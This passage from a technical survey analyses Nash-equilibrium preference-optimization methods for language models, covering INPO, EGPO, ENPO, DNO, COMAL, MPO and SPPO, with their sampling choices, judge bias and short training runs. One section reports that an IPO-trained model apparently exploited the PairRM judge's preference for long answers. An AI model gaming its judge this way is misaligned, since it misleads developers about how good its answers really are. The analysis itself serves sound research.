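INPO needs neither win rates nor the normalizer. Let D(y) be the part of a response's new log-probability that the pull towards the old policy and the reference does not explain:

D(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ηβ) log πₜ(y) − ηβ log μ(y).

For the exact update, D(y) − D(y′) equals η[P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)] for every pair, because the normalizer cancels in the difference. INPO samples two responses from the current policy, asks which one wins, and minimizes the average of

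(D(winner) − D(loser) − η/2)².

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss differs from the one with true win rates only by a constant, so both have the same minimizer. In the expanded square, the labels affect only the cross term, whose average is −4η times the average of [P(y ≻ πₜ) − 1/2] D(y) over responses y from πₜ. Expanding the loss with true win rates gives the same term. The win rate against πₜ appears because the second response is a random draw from πₜ, so one label is an unbiased estimate of it.

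The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from the current policy. Zhang and colleagues instead sample eight responses per prompt, run an 11-comparison tournament to find the best and the worst, and train only on that pair, provided the best beats the worst in a final comparison. The tournament takes fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but it changes what the loss optimizes.

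Suppose the judge ranks responses consistently and their win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The exact update makes D rise in proportion to the win rate. A cruder update fits best-and-worst pairs much better by giving every response in the top half the same D and every response in the bottom half a D that is η/2 lower. Its error is zero unless all eight responses fall in the same half, which happens less than 1% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.002η², compared with 0.094η² for the exact update. The best fit to such data therefore hardly distinguishes a good response from an excellent one, and the logits no longer move along Pπₜ, as the contraction argument requires. Zhang and colleagues leave finite-sample analysis to future work.

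### Which responses the trainer compares

EGPO takes single gradient steps instead of minimizing a loss at each round, which makes it sensitive to how the trainer draws response pairs. Zhou and colleagues show that each update is a gradient step on a version of the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss. For a pair y and y′, this loss is the squared difference between the current log-ratios and the values they would have if the regularized equilibrium condition held against the chosen opponent. Its gradient is the error in the logits, θ − θ_ref − Pπ/β, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on how the trainer draws pairs.

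If the pairs are sampled uniformly from all responses, the matrix scales every logit's error by the same factor, apart from a constant that normalization removes, so the gradient step is exactly the step in the theorem. If both responses come from the current policy π, the factor for each response is proportional to π(y). The logit of a response with probability one in a million then moves about 100,000 times more slowly than that of a response with probability 0.1. Minimizing the loss exactly would avoid this problem, because the minimizer is the same for any sampling distribution that gives every response positive probability.

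Label noise is less of a concern here, because Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient is correct on average when each training example has two yes/no labels, one for each response in the pair against the same opponent. Uniform sampling is harder, because almost every uniformly drawn string is meaningless. They aim to sample uniformly from meaningful responses, and approximate this by sampling from the current policy with top-k 10 and temperature 2. At each position, the sampler keeps the 10 most likely tokens and takes the square root of the ratios between their probabilities, so a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely.

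This flattens the distribution but leaves it far from uniform. If each token in one 100-token response is twice as likely as its counterpart in another before flattening, the first response is still about 10¹⁵ times as likely afterward, ignoring the renormalization at each token. A token outside the top 10 can't appear. The sampling distribution also changes with the policy, so if training narrows the range of responses, it also narrows the range of comparisons.

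### When sampling from the policy is not enough

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that poor coverage can defeat INPO entirely. They construct a game in which INPO draws n pairs per round for T rounds. If

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the duality gap of the regularized game stays above a fixed constant throughout the run. For δ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this covers every run with fewer than about 1.8 billion pairs. At β = 0.1 the result rules out almost nothing, because exp(2.5) is only about 12.

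A simple game shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose one response always beats the others, and the others tie. At the regularized equilibrium, the winning response's odds are its reference odds multiplied by exp(1/(2β)). If β = 0.01 and the response's reference probability is e⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion, the equilibrium still gives it almost all the probability. With exact win rates, a tabular policy raises the winning response's logit from the first update. A trainer that samples from the policy gets only ties, which provide no learning signal, so it keeps sampling the same responses. A network might raise the probability of the winning response by generalizing from similar ones, but the convergence theorems do not guarantee this.

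Nan and colleagues propose Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), which adds a second policy, the explorer, to collect better data. Each round has three steps:

1. The trainer draws pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, adds them to the pairs from previous rounds, and estimates the win rate of every response in the collection against the current policy.
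2. The new policy minimizes a squared loss on these pairs, plus a term that rewards high likelihood on the current policy's own samples. This term keeps the new policy close to the old one.
3. The new explorer is the policy under which the trained policy could still disagree most with some alternative, relative to how closely the existing data constrain that disagreement.

This removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but the guarantee applies to the uniform mixture of all policies or to the policy with the smallest duality gap, not to the last policy. An operator would need a way to identify the policy with the smallest gap. The analysis also assumes that the policy class contains the exact update of almost every policy in it, and it uses batches whose size grows with the cube of the round number.

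The practical version, DENPO, replaces the search for an explorer with a surrogate that takes less compute. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times for each setting and report AlpacaEval scores under two judges. At the default step size, INPO scored slightly higher than DENPO (45.8% against 44.3% with the GPT-4 Turbo judge). With steps eight times as large, INPO fell to 26.8%, below the starting model's 28.6%, while DENPO reached 47.9%. DENPO is clearly more stable at large steps, but the experiment does not show that exploration is the reason, since DENPO also adds the stabilizing term and selects its training pairs differently. INPO also did not fail in the way the theorem describes. At its default β of 0.0025, the theorem's condition covers runs of more than 10⁴¹ pairs, yet INPO improved substantially on the starting model.

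### What a biased judge does to the equilibrium

Unlimited samples and perfect coverage would still leave the trainer solving the judge's game instead of people's. Let P̂ be the judge's preference probabilities and suppose that they differ from the true P by at most ε for every pair. Let π̂ be an equilibrium of the judge's game. For any response y,

P(y ≻ π̂) ≤ P̂(y ≻ π̂) + ε ≤ 1/2 + ε.

The first step holds because averaging over π̂ cannot make the error larger than ε. The second holds because no response beats π̂ more than half the time in the judge's game. The true duality gap of π̂ is therefore at most 2ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, no response beats π̂ more than 55% of the time under the true preferences. If training stops short and leaves a gap of g in the judge's game, the same argument bounds the true gap by g + 2ε.

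A policy with a small gap can still be very different from the equilibrium policy. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 51% of the time, but the judge estimates 49%. The equilibrium policy under the true preferences always produces A, while the one under the judge's estimate always produces B, although neither response is much worse than the other.

The KL penalty softens the jump. With a uniform reference and β = 0.01, the true regularized equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.73 and the judge's gives it 0.27. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.525 and 0.475. This holds in general, by the identity behind the contraction argument. Subtract the two equilibrium conditions and take the inner product with the difference between the policies. The true preferences cancel except where the judge disagrees with them, which leaves

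KL(π_β‖π̂_β) + KL(π̂_β‖π_β) ≤ (ε/β) ‖π_β − π̂_β‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences in probability. By Pinsker's inequality the left side is at least the square of that sum, so the sum is at most ε/β. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, judge bias can move at most a quarter of the probability from some responses to others. At β = 0.01 the bound is 5, which says nothing, because the sum never exceeds 2. Lowering β to get closer to the original equilibrium thus makes the policy more sensitive to the judge's mistakes.

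A bound on the error for every pair is a strong assumption, since developers normally know only a judge's average accuracy. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, study the average case for methods that reweight a model's responses without training it. They measure the judge's root-mean-square error over pairs of responses from the reference policy. The best achievable duality gap is proportional to that error times a coverage factor, which equals one over the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response.

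The lower bound uses a judge that gives one response a small advantage over all the others and treats the others as tied with each other. The judge's output is the same whether the favoured response is really the best or a second response narrowly beats it. With 10 equally likely responses, the judge can be wrong by 14 percentage points about a single pair and still have a root-mean-square error of only 2 points. No algorithm that relies on this judge can then guarantee a duality gap below 0.07. For token sequences the coverage factor is extremely large, so good average accuracy guarantees nothing about the equilibrium.

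One cannot infer ε from published accuracy figures either. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models at about 70% and report that pairwise preference models do better. But if people split 70 to 30 on a comparison, even a perfect judge would agree with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time.

Many experiments avoid the question by treating the judge as the truth. Zhou and colleagues explicitly define the game with a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model, so their results measure how well each algorithm solves that model's game. They also describe the judge as non-transitive, because one MPO policy beat the reference less often than a Nash-MD policy did (71.9% against 72.9%) but won 52.7% of direct comparisons with the Nash-MD policy. No single score per policy can account for these results, but they do not form a cycle, since the MPO policy beats both the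 reference and the Nash-MD policy.

### Judges in a working pipeline

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, PairRM preferred the third-round model trained with iterative IPO to the third-round SPPO model. GPT-4 Turbo reversed that ranking on AlpacaEval, where the SPPO model scored 28.5% and the IPO model 20.1%. The IPO model's answers were about 28% longer, and Wu and colleagues believe that it exploited PairRM's preference for long answers. A policy that does well in the game it trains on can therefore still do badly in the one its developers care about.

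*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) documents more such problems in a reimplementation of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024. The theoretical algorithm uses win rates against the current policy, but the practical one samples five responses and adds a "gold" response from a stronger teacher model. An annotator model scores all six from 0 to 6 in a single query, and the algorithm then trains on pairs whose scores differ enough. Tsai and colleagues ran each setting once, in 2024, with GPT-4o as the main annotator.

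Some of GPT-4o's replies contained fewer scores than responses or mixed up the responses' numbering. The pipeline discarded these replies, so the affected prompts contributed no training pairs. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. If it happened more often for long or unusual responses, it biased the data as well as shrinking it.

The gold response always came last in the query, so any effect of position on the scores applied to it systematically. Judges that compare two responses have a similar problem. If the order affects the judge's answer, the estimated probabilities that each response beats the other no longer sum to one, which breaks the identity that the convergence proofs rely on. Querying the judge in both orders and averaging the results restores the identity. In their evaluation, Hosseini and colleagues query the judge in both orders and record a draw when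 the answers disagree.

Scores can also depend on the other responses in the query. The average score of GPT-4o's gold responses fell from 4.86 in the first round to 4.26 in the third, while the Llama model's responses improved. Each round used different prompts, so harder prompts may explain the decline. But if a response scores lower when it appears alongside better ones, the payoffs change as the policy changes. The convergence theorems assume a fixed preference matrix.

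The score margin is supposed to justify the practical algorithm's simpler loss. In the theoretical algorithm, the target probability for a pair is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is a response's win rate against the current policy. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target never exceeds σ(1), about 0.73. The practical algorithm uses the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which sets the winner's target to 1. For a pair that always receives the same label, this loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap grows, so unlike the theoretical loss, it has no finite minimizer.

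Rosset and colleagues rescale the win rates and keep only pairs with large margins to make the approximation more reasonable. But a two-point difference on a six-point rubric is not a calibrated difference in win rate, and Tsai and colleagues did not test how closely the two correspond. Raising the minimum margin from one point to five cut the training pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the length-controlled AlpacaEval score varied by only 2.4 points. This small variation is better evidence that the benchmark is insensitive to the choice of pairs than that the approximation is accurate.

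GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, scored all the candidates, was one of the two evaluation opponents and judged the evaluation. Because it tends to rate its own answers highly, Tsai and colleagues relaxed the margin from two points to one when the student's response beat GPT-4o's. They had no way to tell whether a given difference reflected bias or quality.

Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much judges favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average score was about 24% when the judge had also generated the data, and 3–9% when the judge and the generator belonged to the same model family. These figures come from other settings, so they can't be used to correct for the bias here.

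When Llama 3.1 70B replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the student's gain on AlpacaEval against GPT-4o fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. GPT-4o may be the better annotator, or it may prefer the kind of answers it had rewarded in training when it acts as the judge. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because GPT-4o judged both runs.

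## Stopping the inner optimization early

Even with a perfect judge, training would differ from what the theorems assume, because gradient steps only approach the exact solution that defines the next policy. An inner loop of gradient steps approximates each policy update, and an outer loop repeats the updates. For example, *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) approximates each INPO update with a single pass over about 10,000 prompts in batches of 32. The inner loop therefore ends after about 310 gradient steps, whether or not the loss has reached its minimum.

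### How accurate each update has to be

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the damage from unfinished updates for the proximal point method, a classical way of solving games. Each outer step solves the regularized game with an extra KL penalty for moving away from the previous policy πₖ. The extra penalty has strength β/η, so in this method η is a ratio between two penalties and not a step size. Up to a constant, the logits of the exact solution satisfy

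β(θₖ₊₁ − θ_ref) + (β/η)(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ) = Pπₖ₊₁.

This is the idealized update from the contraction argument in different notation, so a trainer has to approximate it. The extra penalty makes the approximation easier because a more strongly regularized game allows larger steps.

For an exact solution, the left side minus the right side is the same number for every response. For an approximate one it varies. Let ε be the square of half the difference between its largest and smallest values, averaged over prompts. If no outer step leaves a residual above ε, then

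KL(π_β‖πₖ) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π_β‖π₀) + 2ε/β².

Errors do not accumulate, because each outer step also shrinks the errors from earlier steps. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, a run that starts at the reference is at most 5 nats from the equilibrium, and ten outer steps bring the first term below 0.1 nat. More steps do not reduce the second term, which equals 200ε at β = 0.1, so keeping it to 0.1 nat requires a residual of 0.0005. The imbalance between the two sides, measured in win rates, can then differ by at most 4.5 percentage points from one response to another. At β = 0.01, keeping the second term to 0.1 nat limits this difference to less than half a point.

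The β² in the floor arises for the same reason as the sensitivity to judge bias. Once a run settles, successive policies are equal and the extra penalty vanishes. The policy is then the exact regularized equilibrium for win rates that are wrong by at most √ε. The argument used for a biased judge bounds the policy's KL distance from the true equilibrium by ε/β², which is half the floor in the theorem.

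The residual is hard to check in a language model because it is determined by the response with the worst imbalance, however rare that response is. A response with probability one in a million has little effect on a loss averaged over samples. Tiapkin and colleagues instead bound the residual by the size of the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which a trainer can estimate. The bound requires a compatibility condition that holds for tabular policies and for a class of parameterizations that can move the policy in all the relevant directions. Nobody has established this condition for a transformer, where a small gradient might only mean that the network cannot express the required change.

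Under these conditions, the full method has a last-iterate guarantee that does not require a tabular policy. The inner loop runs policy-gradient steps in self-play. For any β up to 1, the final policy is, with high probability, within about δ of optimal in the regularized game. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes 1/δ updates and 1/δ² comparisons for a tabular policy with a single prompt, and 1/δ² updates and 1/δ⁴ comparisons for the wider policy class with many prompts. The bound also includes the network's approximation error, which further training does not remove.

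### Nash Prox: a moving average instead of an inner loop

The practical version, Nash Prox, never stops to solve a game. It keeps the trained policy, the fixed reference and a third model, the target, which stands in for the previous outer policy. The trainer samples two responses y and y′ from the current policy, obtains the judge's estimate p that y beats y′, and takes a gradient step on

(ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′) − (p − 1/2)/(β + β_target))².

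Here ℓ(y) is a weighted average of the policy's log-ratios to the reference and to the target, with weights proportional to β and β_target. After each gradient step, the target's parameters move a fraction κ of the way towards the policy's, so about 1/κ gradient steps correspond to one outer step.

If training converges, the policy equals the target and the second log-ratio is zero. For a tabular policy, the regularized equilibrium is then the only full-support policy at which the expected gradient is zero, so the moving average introduces no bias. However, the proximal-point bound does not cover Nash Prox, because the target moves at every gradient step and averaging the weights of two networks does not produce a policy that solves any particular game.

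Tiapkin and colleagues found it helpful to let κ shrink as 1/(ct + 1), where t counts gradient steps. The inner solutions become more accurate as training goes on, but outer steps become less frequent. Their test on a synthetic game used c = 0.3 and β_target = 10β. If 1/κ gradient steps count as one outer step, 10,000 gradient steps contain only about 27 outer steps. With η = 0.1, the bound after 27 outer steps is still more than a quarter of the initial distance. Actual progress can be faster, since the bound is an upper bound for a different algorithm.

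### COMAL and errors that add up

COMAL uses the same idea to reach the equilibrium of the original game. As in MPO's theory, it solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. Liu and colleagues assume that the original game has an equilibrium with the same support as the initial policy. If each regularized game is then solved exactly, the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the policy never increases, whatever the penalty strength β, so a trainer can change β during a run.

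The original version, *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), proved convergence only for exact solutions. The 2026 version allows approximate ones, provided that the KL distance between the exact and the approximate solution of the t-th game is at most a constant times 1/t⁴. A fixed tolerance would not do. Nash Prox has a permanent reference that keeps pulling the policy back, whereas in COMAL an error in one game carries over into the next reference. An error of size ε can move the policy away from equilibrium by an amount proportional to √ε. With the 1/t⁴ schedule these amounts shrink as 1/t², and their sum is finite. (One line of the proof bounds a log-ratio by a multiple of ε when only a multiple of √ε is justified, but the schedule has room for the correction.)

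Mirror descent on a regularized game converges at a linear rate, so the tightening schedule adds only on the order of log t inner updates. The schedule's constant is a bigger problem because it shrinks exponentially with the number of responses. In the three-response game, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the initial policy, the theorem requires the first solution to be within 2 × 10⁻²⁰ nats of the exact one. Reaching that tolerance at the guaranteed rate takes about 4,300 updates when β = 0.1. For token sequences, the theorem supports the principle that errors must shrink but gives no usable tolerance.

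In practice, Liu and colleagues use INPO as the inner solver. In their larger experiments, they run 18 INPO updates and replace the reference policy every six. They keep ηβ at 1/3. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the step size η is 500 for the first six updates and 10 afterwards, which makes β about 0.0007 and then 0.033. Their theorem for the inner solver requires η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5), which is about 0.0013 for the first six updates and 0.067 afterwards, so their step sizes are too large by factors of about 375,000 and 150.

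In the three-response game with a uniform reference, an exact INPO update with η = 10 and ηβ = 1/3 would nearly triple a small distance from the equilibrium. Six repetitions of the idealized update, which never overshoots, would still leave up to 9% of the KL distance. The six updates therefore do not solve the regularized game in the sense of the proof, unless the gradient steps move the policy much less than the exact updates would.

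The trainer also does not measure when a game is solved. In the 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues replaced the reference policy when training began to "converge or overfit". The theorem requires convergence, which a flat win-rate curve does not distinguish from overfitting.

### What MPO computes with a frozen opponent

In MPO's theory, both players update until they have solved the regularized game. Training two language models at once takes more memory, so Wang and colleagues train one policy π against a frozen copy ν, which serves as both opponent and reference. In each iteration the trainer samples responses from both models and takes four gradient steps to increase

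P(π ≻ ν) − β KL(π‖ν) − (1/η) KL(π‖πⱼ),

where πⱼ is the policy at the start of the iteration. After a set number of iterations, the current policy replaces ν in both roles and a new round begins.

Wang and colleagues do not work out what a fully solved round computes, but one can derive it from this objective. Since ν does not move, the round contains no game. The last term limits the size of each iteration's step without changing the destination, which is the policy that maximizes the first two terms:

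π(y) ∝ ν(y) exp(P(y ≻ ν)/β).

This is the best response to the frozen opponent under the KL penalty, and it is also exactly one multiplicative-weights step of size 1/β from ν. Solving every round fully is therefore plain multiplicative weights, which has no last-iterate guarantee and drifts outward when the equilibrium mixes all the responses. The regularized equilibrium has the same form as this best response, except that the win rates are against π itself, and that difference damps the rotation.

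The language-model experiments set β to 0.2 or 0.3, which corresponds to step sizes of 5 or 3.3. In the three-response game with β = 0.2 and a starting policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), solving the regularized game gives about (0.43, 0.25, 0.33) and lowers the KL distance to the original equilibrium from 0.070 to 0.024. Solving the frozen-opponent round instead gives about (0.58, 0.13, 0.30) and raises the distance to 0.178. After three such rounds, the policy is about (0.04, 0.09, 0.87).

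This example contradicts the paper's lemma that, under the frozen-opponent rule, the policy approaches the regularized equilibrium as a round gets longer. With a frozen opponent, a longer round brings the policy closer to the best response to that opponent. The lemma's proof reuses the inequality for magnetic mirror descent, but that inequality requires win rates against the current policy.

Liu and colleagues also object that MPO's convergence theorems require solving every regularized game exactly. Wang and colleagues do have a theorem for approximate solutions, in which the duality gap after N games falls as 1/√N. However, the theorem assumes a smooth penalty, and its proof uses squared Euclidean distance. The KL penalty is not smooth where probabilities approach zero. The theorem also assumes that the inner loop approximates each game's equilibrium, so it would not apply to a frozen opponent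 even with a smooth penalty.

The derivation treats a response's payoff as a single win rate. Taken literally, the pseudocode in the appendix assigns that win rate to every token and sums over the tokens, which would also reward longer responses. If the code does this, solving a round produces a best response to a different payoff from the one in the derivation.

COMAL avoids the frozen-opponent problem because INPO samples a new opponent at every update while the reference stays fixed. The first update after the reference is replaced is still a multiplicative-weights step, since the policy and the reference are identical at that point, so the damping begins with the second update.

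### Whether an unfinished round is safer

In practice MPO may never finish a round, and for a table with exact iterations the consequence is easy to calculate. After j iterations with a constant η, the policy is

πⱼ(y) ∝ ν(y) exp(s P(y ≻ ν)), with s = [1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−j)]/β.

Stopping early therefore gives a multiplicative-weights step in the same direction, with a size s below 1/β.

A smaller step increases the KL distance less. Near the centre of the three-response game, a step of size s multiplies that distance by 1 + s²/12, which is about 3.1 for s = 5 and 1.08 for s = 1. Five steps of size 1 cover roughly the same arc as one step of size 5, but they increase the distance by about half instead of tripling it. The policy still moves outward whatever the stopping time, because all the win rates in a round come from the same frozen opponent.

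The general-capability experiments used 7,500 prompts per round in batches of 64, or about 117 iterations. Wang and colleagues lower η linearly from 1 to 0, so exact iterations at β = 0.3 would complete all but about one ten-millionth of the full step. Any early stopping must then come from the four gradient steps within each iteration, which may fall far short of the exact update. One could estimate the actual step size by plotting each response's change in log-probability over a round against its win rate over ν, since the slope is s for a multiplicative-weights step.

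The points need not fall on a line, because taking only a few gradient steps also changes the direction. At the start of a round the policy equals ν, so both KL terms have zero gradient and the penalty has no effect. For a tabular policy, the first gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its win rate minus one half. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the changes for A, B and C are proportional to 0.025, −0.045 and 0.020. Response A gains more than C, although C has the higher win rate and A is already too common. The KL distance from equilibrium therefore grows in proportion to the learning rate, whereas under multiplicative weights it grows only with the square of the step. At (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the first gradient step reduces the KL distance.

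Stopping gradient training early makes the policy take a smaller step, but whether that step is safer depends on the current policy. In a neural network, shared weights further change the step's direction.

### One gradient step per update

An alternative is to design the update so that gradient steps carry it out exactly, as EGPO does for a tabular policy when pairs are sampled uniformly. The IPO loss is quadratic in the logits, and uniform sampling gives it the same curvature in every direction that changes the policy. Each gradient step therefore moves the policy straight toward the minimizer, and the learning rate determines what fraction of the way it goes.

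EGPO needs two such steps per update, while OMWU needs only one. Liu and colleagues write OMWU as a single proximal update from πₜ with 2Pπₜ − Pπₜ₋₁ in place of the win rates. A squared loss on uniform pairs with these targets therefore yields OMWU in one gradient step. But the trainer has to compare new responses with those of both the current and previous policies, so it must keep either the old model or its responses.

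This removes the inner loop, along with its residual and the need to decide when a game is solved. The tabular proofs then apply to the gradient step itself rather than to a minimizer that training may never reach. They still require that win rates be exact or have well-behaved noise, that step sizes stay within the theorems' limits, and that each logit move independently of the others. Removing the loop also does not necessarily save GPU time. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO out of their language-model experiments because its reference implementation repeatedly moved optimizer states in and out of GPU memory. They estimated that each configuration would take on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours.

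Uniform sampling also remains impractical for text. Tiapkin and colleagues analyze Online IPO, which takes one gradient step on the same kind of loss but draws both responses from the current policy. Apart from scaling and clipping, its gradient is the same as that of a simple self-play policy-gradient method. They prove that, with exact gradients, the last policy converges at a linear rate, up to the network's approximation error, if βm ≥ G². Here G limits how fast the policy can change with its parameters, and m measures how steep the objective is when the policy is suboptimal. For a tabular policy, the smallest β that meets this condition depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for token sequences. With sampled gradients, the proof also requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of updates, because the best response changes as the policy changes.

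They leave open whether Online IPO needs the condition on β or only the proof does. Near the equilibrium, a short derivation shows that the algorithm does not need it. Let J contain the derivatives of the logits with respect to the network's weights, and let H = diag(π) − ππᵀ. Suppose the network can represent the regularized equilibrium and its weights deviate from it by a small amount d. With exact gradients, one step changes d in proportion to

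−(β JᵀHJ − JᵀHPHJ) d.

The second matrix is antisymmetric because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes of every comparison sum to one. To first order, it therefore rotates d without lengthening it. The first matrix shrinks every deviation that affects the policy. For any positive β, small enough steps therefore return the policy to equilibrium, even though the weights are shared.

Uniform sampling lacks this protection. It replaces the left-hand H in both terms with a multiple of the identity (apart from a constant that normalization removes), which makes the step exact for a table. In a network, however, the second matrix is then generally no longer antisymmetric, and when β is small it can push the policy away from the equilibrium.

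The result for Online IPO holds only near the equilibrium. It does not cover how training gets there from the reference policy, nor does it cover noisy gradients, large steps, or a network that cannot represent the equilibrium. Convergence can also be extremely slow, because the probabilities of rare responses hardly change when the trainer samples from the policy.

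## Training for only a few rounds

Even with exact updates, the convergence theorems would mostly describe long runs, while language-model experiments usually stop after three or four rounds. The table shows run lengths for six of the methods. The DNO row describes the reimplementation by Tsai and colleagues, and the MPO row describes the general-capability experiment.

| Method | Rounds | Prompts per round | Gradient steps per round | What changes between rounds |
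|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 3 | About 20,000, all new | About 313 | The latest policy becomes the opponent and the starting point |
| INPO | 3 | A new set, size not reported | Not reported; batches of 128 | The latest policy becomes the opponent; the reference stays fixed |
| DNO | 3 | About 21,300, all new | About 1,600 to 2,200 | The latest policy supplies the samples and becomes the reference |
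| MPO | 4 | 7,500, all new | About 470, in 117 iterations | The latest policy becomes both opponent and reference |
| COMAL | 18 | About 10,000 | About 310 | The opponent changes every time, the reference every sixth time |
| EGPO | None | Not applicable | Two per policy update | The reference stays fixed |

Most of the step counts are the number of training examples divided by the batch size. For SPPO, a prompt's winner and loser count as one example. The DNO range is for Mistral 7B and includes pairs from earlier rounds. Some runs have been longer. Tsai and colleagues report that the largest run in the original DNO paper had six rounds and about ten times as many prompts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a much smaller model, with iterative algorithms for up to 42 updates.

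### Rounds, updates and prompts

The theorems use different units of time. For SPPO and INPO, a round is one policy update, so T = 3. MPO has a linear rate for the updates within a round, but its theorem on reaching the original equilibrium is stated in rounds and gives no rate. At MPO's β of 0.3 and a step size of 1, 18 exact updates against the current policy would cut the KL distance to the regularized equilibrium a hundredfold, so a round of 117 iterations would be more than enough if the opponent were not frozen. Because the opponent is frozen, the relevant count is MPO's four rounds.

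An entire SPPO run makes three updates in roughly 940 gradient steps. EGPO makes an update every two gradient steps, so the same number of steps would produce about 470 updates.

For a tabular policy, both counts are too high. A table has separate entries for each prompt, so a gradient step changes only the entries for the prompts in its batch. SPPO, MPO and the reimplemented DNO use a disjoint set of prompts in each round, so without replayed data, a tabular policy would change its answers to any given prompt in only one round. It would hardly change its answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, because Tsai and colleagues found at most 13 of them in the UltraFeedback data that both they and Wu and colleagues used for training.

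Any convergence or rotation in a language model's answers over three such rounds therefore depends on shared weights carrying the effect of training on one prompt over to others.

### What the rates guarantee after three updates

Suppose every prompt receives three exact updates, which is a generous assumption. With β = 0.1 and the crude value L = 1 for the sensitivity of win rates, magnetic mirror descent's largest allowed step is 0.1, and each update divides the KL distance by at least 1.01. At that minimum rate, a hundredfold reduction takes about 463 updates, and three updates remove about 3% of the distance. With the sharper value L = 1/2, three updates remove 11%.

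INPO's 1/T bound is much weaker over short runs. A run that starts at the reference policy is at most 1/(2β) nats from the regularized equilibrium, and the bound drops below 1/(2β) only after about 64/β rounds. This is 640 rounds at β = 0.1, and 38,400 at the β of 1/600 that Zhang and colleagues used.

They also kept the step size constant instead of shrinking it as the 1/T bound requires. Their bound for a constant step size η adds at least 8η² nats every round. They used η = 200 (reported as its inverse, 0.005), so the bound adds at least 320,000 nats per round, while the run starts at most 300 nats from the equilibrium.

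Averaging the policies does not make the guarantee useful for a short run. For multiplicative weights with the best step size for three rounds, the bound on how far a response y can beat the mixture is √(log(1/π₁(y))/6), where π₁ is the starting policy. The bound is informative only when it is below one half, which requires y to have a starting probability above 22%. For a 100-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the bound is informative only with more than 100 rounds.

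Progress can be faster than these bounds imply. In the three-response game near equilibrium, with β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, three plain regularized updates remove 21% of the KL distance. At INPO's setting of ηβ = 1/3, the idealized update, which uses win rates against the next policy, would remove at least 70% in three steps and 99% in 12. Three rounds are too few mainly because the updates a trainer can compute need small steps to remain stable.

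### How far three rounds turn the policy

In the same small game, convergence is hard to recognize from a short run. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.5, each linearized update keeps 95% of the old deviation from equilibrium and adds a perpendicular component 14.4% as long as that deviation. This rotates the policy about 9 degrees around the equilibrium, so a full cycle takes about 42 updates. After three updates, the policy has rotated 26 degrees and is 11% closer to equilibrium. Under multiplicative weights with the same step size, it has rotated 25 degrees and is 3% farther away.

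The KL distance to the equilibrium distinguishes these two runs after a single update, but measuring it requires knowing the equilibrium. A benchmark score gives much less information. If the score depended only on how far the policy still deviates in its original direction, both runs would appear to improve, since that deviation shrinks by 20% in the first and 6% in the second.

Over a few updates, the duality gap can move in the wrong direction even when it is measured exactly. At a fixed distance from this equilibrium, the gap varies by a factor of two depending on the direction of the deviation. Over three updates, the converging run's gap can therefore rise by as much as 47%, while the diverging run's gap can fall by as much as 37%. Determining whether the swings are growing or shrinking requires comparing one swing with the next, which takes at least half a turn around the equilibrium,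 or about 21 updates.

Larger steps complete a cycle in fewer rounds. A fully solved round against a frozen opponent at β = 0.1 is a multiplicative-weights step of size 10. Each such round turns the policy by about 71 degrees, so a cycle takes about five rounds. Each round also triples the policy's distance from equilibrium. Wang and colleagues used β = 0.2 and β = 0.3, at which a round turns the policy by 55 and 44 degrees respectively. Their three-round and four-round runs would both end just short of half a cycle, too early to compare the swings.

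A method's nominal step size is not a reliable measure of how far one round of training moves a language model. With SPPO's η of 1,000 and a starting policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), exact updates would put almost all the probability on C after the first round, on B after the second and third, and on A after the fourth. Each of these policies loses almost every time to its best opponent. SPPO's models improve instead, which suggests that a few hundred gradient steps make only a small part of the nominal update.

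### Improvement that has little to do with the equilibrium

A model usually starts preference training with some bad habits, and any sensible method reduces them. For example, we can add a fourth response, D, to the three-response game and have it always lose to the other three. D starts with a probability of 0.4, and A, B and C share the rest in the ratio 5:3:2. Multiplicative weights with η = 1, which has no last-iterate guarantee, gives the following results.

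| Updates | Probability of D | Duality gap | KL distance from equilibrium | Part of that distance due to the mix of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.078 |

The duality gap falls by less in each of the first three rounds, just as language-model scores often rise by less each round. All the improvement in KL comes from removing D. The mix of the other three responses is already moving away from equilibrium, but the gap keeps falling until the eighth update, where it reaches about 0.20. It then starts to rise, but a developer who stopped after three rounds would have no sign of this.

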